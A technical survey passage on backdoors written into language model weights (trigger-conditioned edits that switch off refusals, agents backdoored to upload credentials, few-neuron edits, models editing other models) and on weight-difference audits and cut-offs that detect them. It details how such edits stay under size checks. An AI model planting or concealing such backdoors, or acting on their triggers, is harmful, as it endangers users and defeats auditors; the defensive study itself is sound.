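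BadEdit was much less successful in a later test by Li, Liu and colleagues, who used it on two layers of three newer models and counted only inputs that the model had originally classified correctly.

| Model | Layers in the model | Attack success, reviews | Attack success, news | Clean accuracy, reviews | Clean accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 20.7% | 0% | 61.7% | 28.7% |
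| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 1.7% | 40.0% | 49.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 10.9% | 0% | 81.9% | 51.5% |

They suggest that newer models are deeper, so later layers dilute the edit. This is hard to reconcile with the original results, because GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, more than any of these models. Both Llama models also scored near chance on at least one task, which makes their results hard to interpret. The test shows that the method does not automatically work on a new model, but it is weak evidence that newer models resist such edits, particularly since a more recent method has worked on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

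### A null-space edit across sixteen layers

Earlier backdoor edits meant to switch off a model's safety training made the model begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request, but it often went on to refuse or give harmless advice. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) addressed this by shifting the model's internal state away from refusal whenever the trigger was present.

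Yin and colleagues found the direction of this shift, z, by averaging the model's internal vectors separately over harmless and harmful prompts, then subtracting one average from the other. Adding such a vector while a model runs is called activation steering, and it normally affects every input. They wrote the effect into the weights instead, so that it depends on the trigger and needs no special software.

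As in BadEdit, the edit changes the output matrices of feed-forward modules. The difference is in how it protects clean behaviour. If the columns of K₀ are keys from clean prompts, the edit must satisfy

ΔW K₀ = 0

This puts the rows of ΔW in the null space of the clean keys, meaning the directions that those keys do not use. A matrix P projects onto these directions, and the edit takes the form ΔW = MP, where M minimises

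‖MPK − αZ‖² + λ‖MP‖²

Here K contains keys from triggered prompts, every column of Z is the vector z, and α sets the strength of the shift. The last term, λ times the squared Frobenius norm of the weight change, penalises large edits. Like *AlphaEdit*, the method treats the least-used directions as if they were unused.

Yin and colleagues applied this to layers 5 to 20. The next table gives their results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that safety-trained models should refuse. The last column compares the edited model's average performance on instruction-following, truthfulness and mathematics tests with the original model's.

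| Model | Harmful answers with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger | Original model without trigger | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.5% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 97.2% |

Poisoned fine-tuning achieved 41.0%, 44.7% and 51.6% with the trigger, so it was more successful on the Qwen model. But it did more damage elsewhere, cutting Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics from 74.6% to 48.8%, while the edit cut it only to 74.0%.

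The null-space constraint was essential to hiding the backdoor. Without the constraint, the edited Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of requests with the trigger and 63.7% of requests without it, and retained only 61.2% of its performance. Ordinary testing would expose such a model. The choice of trigger mattered too. With the common word "here" as the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 61.3% of requests even when the attacker had not added it.

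Yin and colleagues did not publish the norm of the edit, either per layer or in total. The penalty makes the edit smaller, while protecting clean inputs generally makes it larger. Spreading the edit across layers doesn't reduce its size in each one, because the method calculates every layer's edit independently to produce the full shift, whereas BadEdit divides one shift among the layers. Sixteen edits of equal norm have four times the total norm of one.

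In the formula, every column of Z is the same vector, so the change to each matrix can push the output in only one direction and has rank 1. An auditor who found sixteen matrices whose differences from the base were almost exactly rank 1 would have good reason to investigate. If the attacker had added the edit to a genuine fine-tune, the other changes could hide this pattern.

### Comparing the footprints

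The methods change very different sets of weights. In the next table, the ranks for the two closed-form edits are upper limits derived from their formulas, before rounding. BadEdit's limit is 30 because it uses 15 triggered texts and up to 15 clean ones. The parameter share for the null-space edit is calculated from the dimensions of Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Example model | Matrices changed | Share of parameters in those matrices | Highest possible rank of each change |
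|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training of all weights | GPT-2 XL | All | 100% | Full |
| Poisoned LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B | 196 | 87.7% | The adapter's rank |
| BadEdit | GPT-2 XL | 3 | 2% | 30 |
| Null-space edit | Llama-3-8B | 16 | 12% | 1 |

Li, Li and colleagues report that BadEdit changes about 31 million weights in GPT-2 XL and 200 million in GPT-J. They don't report the norm of the change, so an auditor can't tell from their paper whether a limit of, say, 1% per matrix would catch the edit.

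BadEdit's three altered matrices would expose it immediately in a checkpoint offered as an exact copy of GPT-2 XL, however small the change, but a list of changed matrices would not reveal it in a declared fine-tune of all the weights, because every matrix would be expected to change.

### Whether spreading hides the change

The researchers who developed these methods spread their edits mainly to make them work better. Li, Song and colleagues wanted the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues, who were not designing an attack, shared their edits among layers because earlier work had linked smaller weight changes to greater robustness. Li, Li and colleagues kept the sharing rule for stability, but also say that the wide choice of layers makes BadEdit stealthier.

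In these papers, "stealthy" mostly means that the model behaves normally without the trigger. None of the three attacks was tested against a defence that compares the edited model's weights with the base model's. Yin and colleagues tried three defences that don't look at the weights. Two examine the input, and one adds a safety reminder to the prompt. These reduced the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%. For these methods, the idea that a diffuse edit can pass a check on the size of the weight change therefore rests mainly on theory.

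The evidence for LoRA is more direct. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored versions of two Qwen3 models that work as software agents. When the system date reached 2026, the agents added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The researchers also trained benign models in the same way, using the same conversations without the poisoned copies.

They compared each model with its base using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For a given matrix, this is the largest difference between the two models in the share of weights below any one value. A result of 0.0067 means that the shares differ by at most 0.67 percentage points. Each model's score is the result for its most changed matrix.

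| Model | Benign fine-tune | Backdoored fine-tune | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored model moved further in both cases, even when Pallakonda and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps. Spreading the change through LoRA adapters did not hide it. However, the benign 8-billion-parameter model scored about four times as high as the backdoored 4-billion-parameter one, so a fixed limit low enough to catch the backdoored model would also reject the larger benign one.

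The statistic can also miss changes that a direct subtraction would find. It compares the overall distribution of weights, so if one weight rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and another falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the score stays the same. Pallakonda and colleagues' attack was not designed to evade this method, and an adaptive attacker might reduce the gap. The audit also depends on knowing how the supplier trained the model, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test how well it works when the supplier's description is wrong.

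## Edits confined to a few weights, and why few is not the same as small

A backdoor trained through LoRA can change most of a model's weights. Other backdoors change only a few thousand of the base model's billions of weights. The norm of such an edit can be tiny or very large, depending on which weights the attacker changes.

### The cost of using fewer weights

The formula for the smallest edit to a matrix assumed that the attacker could change every weight in it. Suppose instead that the attacker changes only k of the matrix's n columns. Only the matching k entries of the input x can then contribute to the shift δ, and the smallest possible norm is

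‖δ‖ / ‖x_S‖

where x_S contains just those k entries. If the entries of x are similar in size, x_S is √(k/n) times as long as x, so the edit has to be √(n/k) times as large.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an input of length 64 and a required shift of length 32. In the table's first three rows, the shift is spread evenly over all the outputs.

| Weights the attacker changes | Number changed | Frobenius norm | Relative norm | Largest change |
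|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.00012 |
| 64 columns | 262,144 | 4 | 4.9% | 0.0078 |
| One column | 4,096 | 32 | 39% | 0.5 |
| One row, with the whole shift on one output | 4,096 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.0078 |

The last two edits change the same number of weights, but one is 64 times as large as the other. An edit confined to a few columns has to be larger because it uses little of the input. Restricting the rows instead doesn't increase the edit's size if the attacker needs to shift only a few outputs.

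In language models, an edit confined to a few weights can have a large or a small norm. An edit that works through a single hidden neuron can use only one column of the feed-forward module's output matrix, so it must change that matrix more than an edit spread over many columns would. The attacker can reduce this change by making the neuron respond more strongly to the trigger, but that requires enlarging the neuron's input weights. In the matrix that scores the vocabulary at the end of the model, each row belongs to one token, so an edit that only has to raise one token's score can change few weights and also have a small norm.

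### Six edits to one model

Liu and colleagues had a language model plant the same backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B six times, three using film reviews and three using reviews of businesses. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point each time.

| Reviews used | Weights changed | Relative norm of the most changed matrix | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 6,144 | 8.58% | 99.8% |
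| Film | 16,777,216 | 8.63% | 99.0% |
| Film | 16,734,339 | 0.29% | 92.1% |
| Business | 16,733,648 | 0.33% | 100% |
| Business | 16,733,649 | 0.36% | 100% |
| Business | 16,734,765 | 0.63% | 100% |

The edit that changes the fewest weights has a relative norm about 30 times that of the smallest edit. It rewrites one neuron's two input rows and its output column, each 2,048 weights long. In the most changed matrix, it alters only one of 8,192 rows, but the change has 8.58% of the whole matrix's norm, which is almost eight times the norm of a typical row. Changing many weights doesn't guarantee a small norm either, as the second edit in the table shows.

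The single-neuron edit was also the most selective of the six. Inputs that resembled the trigger, such as two section signs instead of one, raised the edited model's error rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, compared with 11 points for the worst of the other edits. But the editing model produced this kind of edit in only one of 18 runs across three target models, so it is unclear how often the approach would work.

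### The Phi-2 edit and the row outlier score

Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2 with an edit that was small and also confined to few weights. The backdoor makes the model produce a short marker word when the trigger is present. The edit changed 6,092 of 2,779,683,840 weights, with a Frobenius norm of 0.346 and a largest change of 0.0937. If Phi-2's weights have a typical size of 0.02, the relative norm for the whole model is about 0.03%, half that of the smallest full fine-tune Khilar measured.

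The edit changes only the input embedding matrix and the output matrix that scores tokens. A row in the embedding matrix has no effect unless its token appears in the input, and a row in the output matrix directly changes only one token's score. This helps explain why the edit barely changed the model's outputs on the eight reference prompts. Two GPT-2 models that Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed differed from each other about 3,800 times as much in KL divergence as the edited model differed from the original.

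But the row outlier score was 226. The auditor computes this score by taking the norm of each row's change and counting how many standard deviations the largest norm lies above the average. Tanveer flags any row that scores above 3.

The score of 226 says nothing about the size of the edit. Suppose one row of a matrix with n rows changes by a distance d and the others don't change. The average change is d/n and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n, so the score is

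(d − d/n) / (d√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1)

The distance cancels out, so an edit a thousand times smaller would score the same, provided rounding did not erase it. Phi-2's vocabulary matrices have 51,200 rows, so the highest possible score is √51,199, or 226.27, which is exactly the score Tanveer reports. A single changed row in a matrix with 2,048 rows would score only 45, so scores from matrices with different numbers of rows are not directly comparable.

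If k rows change equally, the score falls to √((n − k)/k), which is 160 for two rows and 72 for ten. An auditor should also compute the score for columns, because rewriting a neuron's output column alters one entry in every row and may leave no row looking unusual.

A weight change can score high without producing a working backdoor or being malicious. Tanveer's edits to Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model scored between 92 and 105, but none of the three produced the marker when tested. Tanveer's benign LoRA fine-tune also exceeded the limit of 3.

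### Results on 18 checkpoints

Phi-2 was one of 18 checkpoints from 14 model families, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion parameters. At the standard update size, eight checkpoints produced the complete marker. OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b produced it only after larger updates. Gemma-2-2B did not produce it in the main test but did with three other triggers. The remaining seven never produced it.

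These results don't reliably show which models resist such edits, because each comes from a single run and the runs used different triggers, target outputs and numbers of steps. The run on Mamba-2 stopped early, and Tanveer reconstructed the Gemma-4-31B result after a disk filled up. Tanveer also notes that another group backdoored Gemma-4-31B with a different method.

The small change in Phi-2's predictions was also unusual. Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed below the study's limit for changes in next-token predictions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the most likely next token changed at about 13% of positions. Phi-4-mini's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 33 to 10,894 on the reference prompts, an increase any owner would notice. When the target was a longer output formatted as a tool-use request, Phi-2 failed to produce it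 even after 10,000 steps.

### Weight edits written by language models

Wang and colleagues asked five language models to plant backdoors in target models by editing the weights directly. The editing models could inspect a target's weights but could not run the target, compute gradients or see any examples from the task. One target was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which classified news articles. The backdoor was meant to make it answer "Sports" when an article ended with the word "flag".

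The next table compares edits by GPT-6 Astra, the most successful editor, with poisoned training. A weight counts as changed if it differs from its value in the model the attacker started from.

| Starting model | Method | Weights changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direct edit | 0.07% | 72.7% | 73.4% | 100% |
| Clean full fine-tune | Direct edit | 0.02% | 94.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
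| Clean full fine-tune | Poisoned training | 99.84% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Clean LoRA fine-tune | Direct edit | 0.11% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Clean LoRA fine-tune | Poisoned LoRA | 96.66% | 95.4% | 94.9% | 100% |

An auditor would rarely see the figure of 0.02%. Clean fine-tuning had already changed almost every weight of the original Qwen model, so an auditor would get this figure only by comparing the backdoored model with the clean fine-tune, which the supplier would have to provide. Wang and colleagues did not measure the norm of any edit, so their results do not show whether a norm threshold would have caught the edits.

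The other two targets were ResNet-18, which classifies photographs, and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. GPT-6 Astra was the only editor to succeed on all three.

| Editor | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: clean accuracy | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | Digit network: weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.9% | 94.8% | 1.3% | 92.0% | – |
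| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 94.5% | 100% | 90.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 94.5% | 100% | 83.5% | 913 |
| Kimi-V3 | 0.9% | 80.7% | 100% | 85.8% | 1,052 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.5% | 75.5% | 100% | 69.5% | 8,475 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.0% | 94.8% | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1,179 |

All five edits to the digit network had an attack success rate of 100% and left its accuracy unchanged. On the larger targets, the number of changed weights predicted an edit's effect poorly. Tencent Hy4 changed 11.3 million of Qwen's weights without planting a backdoor, while GPT-6 Astra planted one by changing only 119,300. Of the four edits that worked on ResNet-18, DeepSeek's changed the fewest weights (29,769) but reduced clean accuracy the most. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so the table doesn't show how often a new request would succeed.

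### Backdoors in fewer than ten neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) backdoored three models used as software agents, including Gemma-4-31B, by rewriting six or seven neurons in the last feed-forward module of each. The trigger was either a phrase in the user's request or an ordinary string that appeared while the agent worked. It made the agent issue a harmless test command, but an attacker could choose one that steals credentials.

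The next table gives the results for two of the models when the trigger appeared during the agent's work.

| Model | Neurons rewritten | Training examples | Attack success | Mean KL divergence on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

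Zeng and colleagues measured these rates on recorded sessions, checking the model's predictions one token at a time. When Nemotron generated its own text, the command appeared in about 99% of triggered sessions and at most 0.14% of the others. The edited Qwen models completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks without the trigger, compared with 41 for the original, a difference small enough to be chance.

If each neuron's weight vectors have 4,096 entries, as is common in models of this size, the edit to Nemotron changes about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total. The number of neurons edited does not determine how much the edit disturbs clean behaviour. An earlier version edited the same seven neurons, but its KL divergence on clean inputs was 2.82, almost 1,300 times that of the final version. Zeng and colleagues explain that the earlier version can require very large output weights, which amplify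 even slight activity in the neurons on clean inputs.

They also prove that a few neurons can't produce a large effect with small weights. On an input h, a neuron with input rows g and u and output column d can add a vector of length at most ‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ‖h‖² to the residual stream. If N neurons together must produce a shift of length s, at least one of them must satisfy

‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ≥ s / (N ‖h‖²)

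This minimum is larger when there are fewer neurons. It applies to the edited weights themselves, not to how much they changed, and normal neurons may exceed it too.

### Detecting the neurons without a base model

Zeng and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find these edits without the base model, using 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They first gave two language models up to two hours to examine each checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 1% of the unedited ones, but gave no verdict on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited checkpoints and declared another 41% clean.

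They then built a simpler detector, using some checks suggested by language models and others based on how the attack works. Two of the checks test for neurons whose three weight vectors have unusually large or small norms. These two alone flagged 91.4% of edited test checkpoints, but also 32.3% of clean ones. Adding three more checks, two of which compare the vectors' directions, cut the false positive rate to 9.7% without reducing detection.

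The detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test set and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. All the edited checkpoints came from one attack on three base models, and those base models also appeared in the training data. Even if the measured rates held elsewhere, a set of 1,000 checkpoints in which only one had a backdoor would produce about 97 false alarms and at most one correct one.

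Zeng and colleagues also advise model hubs to compare each checkpoint with its declared base, since a backdoored neuron changes a few vectors by a lot. An earlier attack, described in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022), shows why having the base matters. Hong and colleagues altered a small share of the weights in image classifiers by hand, with success rates of at least 96%. They kept every altered weight within the range already present in its layer, so the overall distribution of weights still looked normal, even next to a clean model's.

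Hong and colleagues compared only distributions, and such a comparison, like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, can miss changes that subtracting the original weights would reveal. But in their main scenario, the victim pays someone else to train the model and has no original weights to subtract.

### Two edits with the same norm

An auditor who has the base model can compare the Phi-2 edit with a hypothetical diffuse edit of the same Frobenius norm, which changes every weight by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. Only a 32-bit file would preserve the diffuse edit in full.

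| Measure | Phi-2 edit | Diffuse edit |
|---|---|---|
| Changed-weight count | 6,092 | 2,779,683,840 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| Relative norm, if weights are typically 0.02 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Largest-entry norm | 0.094 | About 0.00004 |
| Highest row outlier score in a 51,200-row matrix | 226 | About 4 |

The largest-entry norm differs between the two edits by a factor of more than 2,000. The row outlier score also separates them clearly, although Tanveer's limit of 3 would flag both. About 70 of the 51,200 rows would exceed that limit by chance.

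The comparison changes when the supplier has also fine-tuned the model. Suppose the Phi-2 edit moves one row of a vocabulary matrix by 0.2, and benign training moves the other rows by amounts whose standard deviation is half their average. The next table shows the effect of adding the edit to fine-tunes of different sizes.

| Relative norm of the benign fine-tune | Relative norm with the edit added | Score of the edited row |
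|---|---|---|
| No fine-tune | 0.03% | 226 |
| 0.1% | 0.105% | About 196 |
| 1% | 1.0005% | About 37 |
| 10% | 10.00005% | About 2.4 |

The total norm of the weight change is almost useless for detecting an edit confined to a few weights. The row score can detect the edit within a small fine-tune, but not within one as large as the supervised training of OLMo 2 1B. In real vocabulary matrices, the row score may stop working at a smaller fine-tune size, because training moves the rows of common tokens much more than those of rare ones.

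The largest-entry norm may still help with a large fine-tune. The learning rate limits the size of each Adam step, so the supplier's stated settings imply a limit on how much any weight could have changed. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a change of 0.0937 would take more than 9,000 steps in the same direction. If the supplier claims to have trained for 1,000 steps, that change needs an explanation. The diffuse edit would pass this check, and adding it to a fine-tune of 0.1% or more would leave the row scores almost unchanged.

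## Setting a size threshold and testing it

To turn any of these measurements into a test, the auditor needs a cut-off, a score above which a checkpoint counts as suspicious. The test's false-positive rate is the share of benign checkpoints that score above the cut-off, and its detection rate is the share of backdoored checkpoints that do. Raising the cut-off lowers both. A high detection rate means little by itself, because a cut-off of zero would flag every fine-tuned checkpoint, backdoored or not.

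The auditor can estimate the false-positive rate by training benign models. The detection rate depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor, so a rate measured on one set of attacks may not apply to another.

### Choosing a cut-off from benign fine-tunes

The simplest way to set the threshold is to train several benign fine-tunes of the same base model, score each one, and use the highest score. If the suspect model is benign and its supplier trained it in the same way, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the others. With n benign fine-tunes, it therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring highest and being wrongly flagged. Five fine-tunes give a false-positive rate of about 17%, and a rate of 1% requires 99 fine-tunes.

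The auditor should then test the cut-off on benign models that were not used to set it. A small test can miss a high false-positive rate. Even if the rate is 39%, six benign models have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. The last column of this table gives the highest false-positive rate consistent with such a test, at 95% confidence.

| Number of benign models | False-positive rate if the cut-off is their highest score | False-positive rate still possible after no alarms in a separate test of this many |
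|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |

An auditor who can't do 99 training runs might assume that benign scores follow a bell curve. A cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the mean then gives a false-positive rate of 1%, provided the auditor knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. If the auditor estimates them from five models, the uncertainty raises the rate to about 5%, and a 1% rate requires a cut-off 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. Five models are also too few to show whether the scores follow a bell curve.

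### One cut-off per matrix or one for the whole model

A cut-off on the whole model's norm is easy to calibrate, but it can miss a large change to a single matrix. Separate cut-offs for each matrix would catch that change but produce many more false alarms. With 200 matrices that vary independently and a 1% false-positive rate for each, 87% of benign checkpoints will have at least one matrix above its cut-off.

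The auditor can avoid this by calibrating the largest result instead. For each benign fine-tune, the auditor divides the norm of every matrix's change by the median for that matrix across the benign models, then keeps the largest ratio. The auditor then compares the suspect's largest ratio with these benign maximums. The matrices don't need to vary independently, because the benign maximums already reflect the number of matrices and any correlation between their changes.

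Dividing by the median stops matrices that always change a lot from dominating. But a matrix whose change varies widely between runs can still set a high cut-off for all the others. The auditor should also look at the smallest ratio, since a matrix that has barely changed may be inconsistent with the supplier's account of the training.

### A file described as an unmodified copy

If the supplier says a checkpoint is an exact copy of the base model, the auditor doesn't need benign fine-tunes to set the cut-off. The right cut-off is zero, because no training should have taken place.

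If a model's digest matches the trusted base's, its weights are unchanged. Digests can differ even when the weights are identical, because saving the weights in a different number of files or editing a file's description also changes the digest. When the digests differ, subtracting the tensors shows whether the weights do too.

Any remaining difference needs an explanation that the auditor can reproduce. If the explanation is a conversion to bfloat16, for example, repeating it on the base model should give identical weights. An auditor who can't repeat the conversion can still check whether each change is too large to come from rounding. The largest change in Tanveer's Phi-2 edit was more than 1,500 times the largest that rounding to bfloat16 could make to a weight near 0.02. Repeating the conversion is the better test, however, because a change within the rounding limit could still be deliberate.

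If the base model is genuine and the comparison is exact, this test detects every edit to the weights. Its false alarms come from conversions the supplier did not mention.

### A declared fine-tune

When the supplier describes the training, the auditor can imitate it by using the same method, learning rate and number of steps on a similar amount of clean data, and repeating the run with different random seeds. The range of results shows how much checkpoints without a backdoor differ when the training setup stays the same.

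Khilar measured this range for three small models. For each layer, Khilar divided the norm of a clean fine-tune's weight change by the median norm for that layer across the clean fine-tunes, so a ratio of 1 is typical. Khilar calculated these ratios separately for attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Model | Range among clean fine-tunes | Largest backdoor edit that could stay within the range, relative to the benign change |
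|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.96–1.05 | 31% |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.85–1.20 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60–1.27 | 79% |

The last column is a calculation, not one of Khilar's results. It assumes that the backdoor edit is at right angles to the benign change, as two unrelated changes to a large matrix nearly are. If the benign change has a typical norm of 1 and the backdoor edit has a norm of b, their combined norm is

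√(1 + b²)

Setting this equal to the top of the range gives the largest b that would go unnoticed. Because the sizes are squared before they are added, even an edit 31% as large as the benign change raises the total by less than 5%.

If benign training changes a matrix by 0.1%, a backdoor edit could therefore change it by another 0.03% to 0.08% without leaving the range. The earlier estimate for an edit spread over 16 layers of a wider model than these was 0.04% to 0.09% per matrix. A norm cut-off would catch some edits of that size and miss others, even when the recipe is known.

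The ranges come from small groups of clean models, and more models could widen them. The clean Qwen models also learned their task poorly (0.57 accuracy), so their range may be unusually wide. But an auditor would still have to measure whether a new base model behaves like SmolLM2 or like Qwen.

### Three checkpoints and a cut-off of 3

Tanveer compared the row outlier scores of three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One had a backdoor written directly into three feed-forward output matrices. The other two were the backdoored and benign LoRA fine-tunes described earlier, which used the same adapter settings.

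| Checkpoint | Highest row outlier score | Matrices changed | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 20.4 | 3 | – |
| Backdoored LoRA | 14.6 | 196 | 2,599 |
| Benign LoRA | 14.1 | 196 | 1,299 |

Tanveer's usual cut-off of 3 flags all three. It catches both backdoors, but it also rejects the only benign model.

A cut-off of 3 suits a single measurement from a bell curve, which exceeds it about once in 740 times. The 196 matrices have roughly 774,000 rows between them, so about 1,000 rows would exceed 3 by chance. If row changes followed a bell curve, a false-positive rate of 1% per checkpoint would require a cut-off of about 5.6. The benign LoRA scored 14.1, so its row changes did not follow a bell curve, and a usable cut-off has to be set from the scores of benign fine-tunes.

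The table has only one model of each kind, which is too few to justify a cut-off. A cut-off of 14.3 would classify all three checkpoints correctly, and a cut-off of 15 would catch the direct edit while passing both LoRA models. But if Tanveer repeated the benign run with another seed, the new model would have an even chance of scoring above 14.1, and the table doesn't show how far above.

The backdoored LoRA scored only 4% higher than the benign one. It also trained on twice as many examples for the same number of passes, so the extra training alone might explain the gap. To show that the backdoored LoRA's score of 14.6 is unusual at the 5% level, Tanveer would need at least 19 benign fine-tunes trained on the same amount of data, all with lower scores.

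The direct edit stands out more, and Tanveer's direct edits to other models scored even higher, at 27.9 for Phi-4-mini and 137.9 for GPT-2. But the possible scores depend on the number of rows in a matrix, and Tanveer reports no scores for benign fine-tunes of those models. For the edited Llama checkpoint, the number of changed matrices is a stronger clue than the score. The edit left 193 of the 196 attention and feed-forward matrices unchanged, which would be suspicious if a supplier had described the checkpoint as a LoRA fine-tune of all of them.

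The backdoored LoRA matches its description, so detecting it requires another kind of evidence. Tanveer ran a test designed to make the model repeat memorised training text, and the backdoor's target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs. The same test found nothing in the direct edit.

Tanveer also built a broader scanner that tries possible triggers and examines what the model writes. Its detection and false-positive rates depend on which verdicts count as alarms. In a test on 22 files, the scanner rated four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also rated all 17 clean files "suspicious". Counting only "backdoored" verdicts as alarms gives a detection rate of 80% with no false positives, while counting "suspicious" verdicts too raises both rates to 100%. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules using these same files, so the rates don't show how it would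 perform on new ones.

### A checkpoint with an unknown recipe

Benign training can change a model's weights by about 0.015% to 100% of their norm, so no single threshold suits every training recipe. Khilar's experiments show that changing one setting is enough to make a calibrated rule unreliable.

Khilar used norm cut-offs to choose which layers to search for backdoors. The main detector looks for traces of a trigger in the weight difference, and one version skipped any layer whose change was too small to look like normal training. The limit was 0.8 times the lowest ratio among the clean fine-tunes, which came to 0.77 for SmolLM2, 0.68 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen. The limit was not used to judge whether a checkpoint was suspicious or clean, so the experiments don't give a detection rate for norms.

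Such a limit can fail even without an attacker. When Khilar trained models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, every layer in both clean and backdoored models fell below the limit, so the detector had no layers left to analyze. Adding more clean models also weakened the rule, because a new model can lower the minimum but never raise it. A cut-off at a fixed percentile would avoid this problem, although estimating a low percentile takes many models.

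Khilar built several adaptive attackers, and some also satisfied the rule, with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy. Another version of the rule compared each layer with the rest of the same checkpoint instead of with other models. It passed the tests by a margin of only 4%, and Khilar expects it to fail eventually. The final method does not use norms to choose layers. Khilar concludes that any rule that selects layers by the size of the suspect model's changes gives an attacker something to adjust.

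Tanveer's adaptive attacks were less successful. They limited the edits to try to evade the weight checks, in some cases by holding row scores below 3. None of the nine completed runs, on five models, produced the full target output. The attack had also failed on one of those models without any limits, and Tanveer cautions that the results don't cover every adaptive attacker. The results suggest that a very tight limit can obstruct this method. But an auditor could not enforce a limit of 3 in practice, because the benign LoRA exceeded it almost fivefold. A limit loose enough to accept that model would leave an attacker much more room.

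Learning rate also caused false alarms in Khilar's main detector. Khilar set the cut-off at the highest score among clean models kept out of the calibration. When the test included clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of the six clean models scored above the cut-off, by 5% and 6%.

Khilar removed these false alarms by multiplying each layer's change by a constant before computing the score, so that the change's norm equals the median for clean fine-tunes. With this rescaling, none of the six clean models exceeded the cut-off, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. The score of one model trained at twice the usual learning rate fell from 23 to 11 times the cut-off.

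The rescaling removes information about the size of the change in each layer. The detector stayed as sensitive and made fewer mistakes, so in these experiments the useful evidence was in the pattern of the change, while its size mostly reflected the learning rate. The detector raised no alarms on the six clean models, but with so few models tested, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

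When the auditor doesn't know the training recipe, the best first step is to ask the supplier for the missing details. If they are unavailable, the auditor can't tell from the total norm of the weight changes whether the checkpoint has a backdoor, but can rescale the changes or compare matrices within the checkpoint. Either method at least removes differences caused by the overall amount of training.

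### Size limits in federated learning

Operators of federated learning systems already limit the size of weight changes. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Next-word prediction on phone keyboards is a common example. In each round, the server sends the current weights to a selection of devices. Each device trains on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model's weights.

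An attacker who controls a device can return any update at all. Averaging dilutes it, so an attacker may multiply it by roughly the number of devices in the round. This makes the update unusually large, and norm clipping is a defence against it. The server chooses a limit M and replaces each update Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖₂ / M)

A norm limit of 3 leaves an update of norm 2 unchanged and scales an update of norm 12 down to a quarter of its size.

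*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested clipping on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The data came from 3,383 people, and 30 simulated devices took part in each round. One of the 30 was malicious and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2.

Limits of 3, 5 and 10 on the size of each device's update, after averaging over 30 devices, allowed the attacker to move the model by at most 0.10, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, although adding a little random noise to the weights helped. The limit that worked was only about one and a half times the size that most honest updates stayed under.

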